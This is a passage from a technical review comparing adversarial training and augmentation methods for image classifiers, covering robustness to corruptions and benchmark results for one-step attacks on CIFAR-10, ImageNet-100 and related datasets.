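| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The two averages are almost equal, and neither shows the large losses on individual corruptions. At the highest severity of contrast change, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with PGD training and to 19.4% with noise training. Both methods helped greatly with frosted glass blur but did not help with motion blur.

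How test images are stored can affect accuracy as much as training does. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noise against the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which use light JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

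Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the pattern of gains and losses by frequency. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of fine detail (high frequencies) than a natural image does. Blur also mostly changes fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast change broad patterns (low frequencies). Lowering the contrast moves every pixel part of the way towards the average, so the change is a faint negative of the image, with the same mix of mostly low frequencies. They proposed that training on attacks or noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which makes it vulnerable to changes in those patterns.

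They tested this by adding noise of a fixed strength, limited to a range of frequencies. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained on attacks or noise. When it contained high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one. Like training on attacks or noise, filtering out fine detail before images reached a network improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast.

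Frequency alone does not explain how training affects robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog evidently has some structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks. AutoAugment, which uses more varied augmentation, worked better. It improved accuracy on nearly every corruption and had the best average of the methods they compared.

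### Tuned noise and learned noise

Noise augmentation had given mixed results against image corruptions until Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tuned it carefully in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and tried nine noise strengths. With the right strength, the method beat almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50.

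Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found out why it matters that half of the training images are clean. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every image, its loss was lowest on images with almost exactly that much noise and higher on images with less, including clean ones. The network had adapted to one strength of noise. A network trained with stronger noise on half of its images largely avoided this and was 85.0% accurate on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for noise on every image. Kireev and colleagues note that this adaptation resembles catastrophic overfitting but leave the connection as an open question.

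N-FGSM also adds noise of one strength to every image, so some of its loss of clean accuracy could have the same cause. Leaving the noise out of some images might recover some of that accuracy, but it might also bring back the collapse.

Rusak and colleagues then train with adversarial noise. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise, separately for each pixel, and learns to make the classifier fail, while the classifier learns to classify the noisy images correctly. The total strength of the noise is fixed. FGSM sets each pixel's perturbation individually, whereas this generator controls only the distribution of the perturbations. It therefore has much less freedom than FGSM, but its noise can be much stronger without hiding the image. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier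 does not forget them. A second version of the method lets neighbouring pixels influence one another, which helped on images corrupted with snow.

In tests by Kireev and colleagues on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the second version was 57.7% accurate on corrupted images. Tuned Gaussian noise reached 55.2% and standard training 47.5%. The comparison slightly favours the learned noise, because they applied it to an already trained network while the other two started from scratch. The generator also passes some Gaussian noise directly to its output, so its noise overlaps with the test corruptions.

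### One-step attacks with a small budget

Researchers disagreed for years on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it improved average performance on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak and colleagues found that it severely hurt performance on ImageNet-C. Kireev and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the size of the perturbations used in training. Earlier studies had mostly tested published networks trained to resist fairly large attacks.

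Kireev and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation budgets. Plain FGSM at 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 82.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%. At 8/255, where they used 10-step PGD because FGSM would have collapsed, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. A larger budget lowers clean accuracy more, and beyond a certain point this loss outweighs the added robustness.

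Attacks limited by Euclidean length followed the same pattern. Average accuracy on corrupted images peaked at 83.4% with a length of 0.1 and fell to 73.7% with a length of 1. The best length varied between corruptions, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. Training with any attack lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, and fog accuracy fell steadily from 88.5% without an attack to 54.1% with the longest one. Most of the corruptions change an image by a Euclidean distance of more than 1, so training on tiny perturbations helped against changes many times larger.

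This use of one-step training differs from that in most of the experiments above. FGSM training is stable at 1/255, so there is no collapse for noise or masking to prevent. This budget is the best for corruptions but a poor choice for defence against strong attacks, because a network trained with it cannot be expected to resist attacks of 8/255.

Mixing clean and attacked images did not much improve the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. Networks trained on 75% attacked images did about as well on corruptions as those trained only on attacked images, and those trained on 25% or 50% did worse. AdvProp, a method that keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, reached 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.2 points more than plain FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 94.7%, 1.4 points more than FGSM's, but training took up to 50% longer.

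Training on small attacks may not help much beyond the benchmark. On ImageNet-100, FGSM training left accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects unchanged at 33.2% and lowered accuracy on a set of unusually difficult photographs from 5.9% to 5.0%.

### Adding an attack to AugMix

AugMix applies several random chains of simple image changes to a photograph and blends the results with the original. Its full version adds a consistency penalty, which grows as the network's predictions for different versions of the same image diverge. AugMix is designed for robustness to corruptions and uses no adversarial attack.

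Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with their own one-step method, RLAT. RLAT perturbs the outputs of several layers inside the network as well as the image, with one gradient step for each. It trained in 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 hours for FGSM and 0.8 hours for standard training. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
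|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| FGSM | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with penalty, and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains from adversarial training and AugMix overlap heavily. RLAT added 9.5 points to standard training but only 1.9 points to AugMix, and 1.0 point when AugMix included its penalty. The overlap was even greater for ordinary FGSM, which added 8.1 points to standard training but only 1.2 points to AugMix, bringing it to 87.8%. That 1.2-point gain may be overstated, because the results by severity give AugMix alone an average of 86.9%, not 86.6%.

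Part of the reason could be that AugMix leaves fewer errors to correct. But FGSM also removed a smaller share of them, about 9% compared with 32% for standard training. If it had removed 32% of AugMix's errors too, the combination would have reached about 91%. The attack and the augmentation must therefore fix many of the same errors.

On the larger images of ImageNet-100, the gains did add up, with RLAT gaining 1.3 points alone and 2.5 points on top of AugMix. With the penalty, RLAT still added 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding RLAT to learned noise gave a further 0.6 points, with a similar drop in clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues repeated RLAT with three random seeds only on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points, so the smallest gains on ImageNet-100 are uncertain.

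Combining AugMix with RLAT also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The average mismatch on CIFAR-10-C was 16.6 points with standard training, 10.8 with FGSM, 6.9 with AugMix and 4.5 with AugMix and RLAT together.

AugMix's advantage may come partly from the similarity between its augmentations and the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier observations that the augmentations most effective on these benchmarks tend to look like the corruptions in them. One AugMix operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, resembles JPEG compression.

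### The cost of larger budgets

When the training attack is strong enough to defend against perturbations of 8/255, augmentation recovers much less of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 10-step PGD attacks and tested it on clean, attacked and corrupted images. They also tried two augmentations that swap the frequency amplitudes of images before the attack. One swaps them between different images, and the other between two copies of an image altered with AugMix's operations.

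| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| PGD, swaps between altered copies | 83.7% | 43.6% | 80.7% |
| PGD, swaps between different images | 65.5% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| PGD, half clean images | 84.7% | 54.3% | 80.8% |

PGD training lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 6.3 points, and adding the AugMix operations recovered 1.8 of those points. Swapping amplitudes between different images improves accuracy on corrupted images in ordinary training, but combined with the attack it lowered both clean and corrupted accuracy by about 17 points. Apparently, an augmentation that works well alone can make the task too hard once an attack is added.

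Mixing in clean images raised all three scores, unlike in Kireev and colleagues' experiments with small attacks. Training on large attacks lowers clean accuracy more, so adding clean images can restore more of it. The gain of almost 10 points under PGD-20 is harder to explain, and Tan and colleagues did not confirm it with AutoAttack.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues report 86.0% on CIFAR-10-C for a ResNet-18 with standard training, over 11 points more than Kireev and colleagues measured for a very similar network. That difference is larger than the effect of most methods in either paper.

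### Attacked and noisy images in one training set

A training set can also include adversarial examples and randomly corrupted ones separately, with no example receiving both changes. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) does this for speech rather than images, training recognisers on FGSM examples together with noisy speech data.

For images, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, compared training sets for a competition in which entrants could change the data but not the training algorithm. Each set had 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images. They trained PreActResNet-18 and a WideResNet on every set and tested them on clean, corrupted and attacked images. The table averages the two networks, and the final score is the mean of the three tests:

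| Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 62.3% | 37.6% | 0.664 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 0.761 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 97.0% | 72.1% | 53.7% | 0.743 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 80.4% | 52.0% | 79.6% | 0.706 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 31.1% | 0.335 |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, similar to the pixel masks in FGSM-Mask. Gaussian noise had the best overall score but was not the best on any of the three tests. Training on PGD images gave the best results on attacked images but worse results than clean training on corrupted ones. Kireev and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also found worse performance on corrupted images with PGD training at 8/255, whereas Ford and colleagues found an improvement.

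Training on FGSM images gave worse results than no augmentation in every test, but this is only weak evidence about ordinary FGSM training. Because of the competition's rules, Liu and colleagues computed all the attacks once, on a network already trained on clean images, instead of recomputing them throughout training. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 keeps about 85% clean accuracy even after it collapses, twice the clean accuracy found here.

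Liu and colleagues suggest that FGSM changes images more visibly than PGD but is a less effective attack. Label leaking is another possible cause, since a network that relied on the fixed FGSM patterns would fail on clean images, which lack them. This would also fit the better results with PGD, a multi-step attack.

Liu and colleagues then built ten mixed sets. The best had 10,000 images with Gaussian noise, 10,000 with salt-and-pepper noise and 30,000 with PGD perturbations at 8/255. Replacing the PGD images with FGSM images at the same budget lowered the score. This is a fair comparison of the two precomputed attacks. But all ten sets combined the same 20,000 noisy images with attacked images, so the experiment cannot show how much the attacked images added to noise alone.

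The test also favours noise in two ways. The attacked test images came from attacks on a fixed group of other networks, not on the finished network. That probably explains why noise alone scored 64.7% on them, although de Jorge and colleagues found that training on noise gave little robustness to direct PGD attacks near 8/255. The clean test images also seem to have been unusually easy, since 99.2% is well above the 95.1% that Kireev and colleagues measured with PreActResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

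## Benchmarks that compare one-step methods under common settings

Published scores for one method can differ by more than the gap between competing methods. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.36% in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, 43.95% in *SORA* and 47.77% in the FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports 45.17% in one table and 48.98% in another, although it describes the settings as the same. These figures span 5 points, while only 2.2 points separate N-FGSM from LIET, one of the strongest one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark.

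Papers differ in the network, the length of training, the learning-rate schedule, the augmentation and which checkpoint they test. Some of the leading models on public leaderboards also train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Any of these differences may explain why a newer method scores higher than an older one tested in a different paper.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used random crops, flips and label smoothing, without extra data. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

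These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations across the seeds:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

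N-FGSM took no longer to train than FGSM and matched GradAlign in about a third of the time. Much of its lead over RS-FGSM probably comes from stability. RS-FGSM's mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs scoring about 46% and a third scoring about 37%, close to plain FGSM's score. If so, N-FGSM beat a successful RS-FGSM run by less than 2 points, and most of the difference in the averages came from the one bad run.

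Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They write that every method uses weight averaging, yet they list PGD both with and without it. N-FGSM should therefore be compared with PGD with averaging, which is 2.7 points more robust but takes 3.6 times as long to train. Even N-FGSM beats the 44.33% that PGD scores without averaging, but that comparison is misleading because averaging raises PGD's score by 6 points.

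### Why plain FGSM scores above zero

*SORA* reports 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain FGSM on the same type of network, the usual result after catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training also collapses under the benchmark's settings, but Pan and Yao keep the best checkpoint, so the final test can use a network from before the collapse. The benchmark's FGSM network has a low clean accuracy of 69.17%, which fits this explanation and is close to the 71.14% from Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM run.

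Weight averaging also helps. Pan examined 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights stayed robust to the end of training in seven of them and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did in the other four. The score of 37.28% therefore measures how much robustness FGSM training can achieve with these two safeguards, and is not evidence that FGSM training is stable.

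Keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy does not always work, because gradient masking can raise that accuracy without making the network robust. ELLE, a method that penalises non-linearity in the loss, averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those AutoAttack figures, and the low run would have passed the PGD-10 check despite having almost no robustness.

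### Newer methods and harder datasets

N-FGSM ranks eleventh on CIFAR-10 among the 19 fast methods in the benchmark, but seventh on Tiny-ImageNet. The table compares AutoAttack accuracy for some of the methods, along with Pan's later weight-reset method, which follows the same protocol:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% |
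| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Weight reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

LIET removes label information during training to prevent collapse. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training instead of from random noise. Saving this information raises its memory use to 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty to RS-FGSM that discourages sudden changes in the loss. It outperformed N-FGSM on both CIFAR datasets and trained slightly faster, so N-FGSM is no longer the best choice even among the methods in the benchmark that need the least compute.

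NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured across a whole batch. It has the best score of the original fast methods on CIFAR-10 but fails on the other two datasets, possibly because of an unsuitable setting. *SORA*'s experiments used a weaker penalty on datasets with many classes, and NuAT then reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100, slightly above N-FGSM's 21.75%. A shared codebase removes many differences between experiments, but it cannot ensure that every method has equally good settings.

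Adding a penalty to N-FGSM does not always improve its results. N-AAER, which adds Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10 and 22.74% on CIFAR-100, lower than N-FGSM alone on both. N-FGSM was already stable at this budget, so there was no collapse for the penalty to prevent.

Every method in the benchmark uses the same crops and flips, so the results allow a comparison of noise with other ways of stabilising one-step training, but they provide no evidence about blur, masking or image mixing. The benchmark also covers only one perturbation budget, 8/255, whereas de Jorge and colleagues found N-FGSM's largest advantages over older methods at higher budgets.

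### The weight-reset method

Pan's method, which grew out of the weight-drift explanation, has the highest AutoAttack score of any fast method on all three datasets. Its reset rule prevents training from collapsing but does not raise the score of a successful run. On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs without the rule collapsed and scored below 8%, while the other two averaged 50.67%, slightly more than the 50.45% with the rule. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered a reset, so the scores there come entirely from the underlying training loss.

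That loss has two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, one applied to each image separately and the other, taken from NuAT, applied across the batch. At the strength that worked on CIFAR-10, the batch-wide penalty reduced accuracy to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, so Pan chose a lower strength for each of those datasets. The competing methods' scores came directly from the benchmark, without retuning. Pan reports AutoAttack scores for the tuning trials, and if those scores guided the choice of settings, the final results are slightly too favourable.

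The ranking also depends on the attack. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET scored 55.97% and the weight-reset method 54.63%, but the weight-reset method scored higher under AutoAttack. A run of Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

Pan used four seeds on each CIFAR dataset and three on Tiny-ImageNet. That many seeds is enough to distinguish N-FGSM from LIET on CIFAR-10, where the gap is several times the standard deviations, but not to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point.

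Pan is an author of the benchmark and also of LIET and the weight-reset method, and researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own methods. But the code is public, and LIET does not come first on CIFAR-10, which is evidence against an obvious bias. Experiments by You and Lee independently support the broader pattern. They measured 45.17% for N-FGSM, 48.41% for FGSM-PGI and 47.75% for FGSM-UAP, which starts from a universal perturbation. Neither they nor *SORA* tested LIET.

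### SORA and the limits of default noise

*SORA* introduces a method of the same name that adapts the attack's step size to the curvature of the loss. It relies on the same second-order approximation as the analysis of abnormal adversarial examples. Let g be the gradient at the noisy image, p its sign and H the matrix of second derivatives. When the loss curves downwards along p, the step size that raises it most is α* = −(g·p)/(pᵀHp). Computing H directly would take too long, but the gradient g′ after a step of size α contains the necessary information because g′ = g + αHp. Substituting this gives

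α* = α / (1 − r), where r = (p·g′) / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

When the loss is a straight line, r is 1 and the formula sets no limit on the step. As the loss bends downwards, r falls and the step shortens. The weight update already computes almost all of g′, so the method takes about as much computation as N-FGSM. In practice, the method replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5 levels), averages r over earlier batches and caps α* at 2ε. It starts from noise of up to ε, gives every colour value its own random step between 0 and α*, and does not clip the result to the budget.

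These are the results for PreActResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Data | N-FGSM, clean | SORA, clean | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | SORA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05% | 79.90% | 43.95% | 43.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.43% | 54.74% | 21.75% | 21.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.66% | 45.30% | 15.77% | 15.38% |
| TissueMNIST | 57.47% | 58.86% | 48.15% | 47.06% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.38% | 57.26% | 15.52% | 18.56% |
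| PathMNIST | 74.86% | 84.88% | 1.90% | 35.54% |

SORA and N-FGSM nearly tie on CIFAR-10 because SORA's α* stayed at its maximum of 16 levels for almost the whole run, so its random steps averaged 8 levels, the same as N-FGSM's fixed step. The ImageNet-100 figures come from a single run, while the others average three seeds.

In these comparisons, noise failed most clearly on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue. N-FGSM scored 55.39% under FGSM, 18.84% under PGD-10 and 1.90% under AutoAttack, a pattern typical of gradient masking. Its AutoAttack scores were also low on three other convolutional networks, between 9% and 19%. PGD-10 training reached 50.70% on PreActResNet-18, so robustness is possible on this dataset.

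N-FGSM's default noise therefore does not protect training in every case. *SORA* reports that a search for better settings for the competing methods found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. SORA's own settings were based partly on limited experiments with PathMNIST, so this dataset was not a completely new test for it.

The paper argues that collapse becomes more likely when perturbations vary too little in size and direction, because the network can overfit to them. In its ablation on PathMNIST, however, removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size, which adjusts to curvature, lowered it to 17.23%.

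### A different loss on top of N-FGSM

You and Lee leave the attack unchanged and replace the training loss. Let z be the network's outputs for the clean image before their conversion to probabilities, z′ the outputs for the attacked image, ŷ the clean image's predicted probabilities and y the correct label as a vector of zeros and a single one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is ŷ − y. In the matrix of second derivatives, the absolute values in row i add up to 2ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ), which is never more than ½. This limits the curvature, and Taylor's theorem then gives

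L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·(ŷ − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Training minimises the right-hand side. The first term is the ordinary clean loss, and the other two discourage the attack from changing the outputs, especially in directions that raise the loss. You and Lee also tried a version that starts with this bound and gradually returns to the usual adversarial loss. Combined with N-FGSM, the gradual version gave these results:

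| Data and network | Clean, N-FGSM | Clean, with bound | AutoAttack, N-FGSM | AutoAttack, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.21% | 80.77% | 45.17% | 46.60% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.26% | 82.66% | 46.64% | 48.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.40% | 51.99% | 23.36% | 25.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 44.96% | 41.97% | 16.70% | 17.18% |

Robust accuracy rose in all four cases, but clean accuracy fell, by more than 3 points on CIFAR-100. With RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10, however, the gradual version lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 39.31%. You and Lee suggest that RS-FGSM produces poor attacks, so the new loss smooths the network in the wrong places. Adding the bound to N-FGSM increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 0.58 to 0.70 hours.

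You and Lee don't report variation across seeds, and their two N-FGSM scores differ by an unexplained 3.8 points, which is more than any gain in the table. The higher score comes from their comparison of perturbation budgets, where N-FGSM reached 34.97% under AutoAttack at 16/255 and their PGD training reached 24.48%. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite at that budget, with PGD training clearly more robust than N-FGSM. The bound also improved N-FGSM at every budget in You and Lee's comparison, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.
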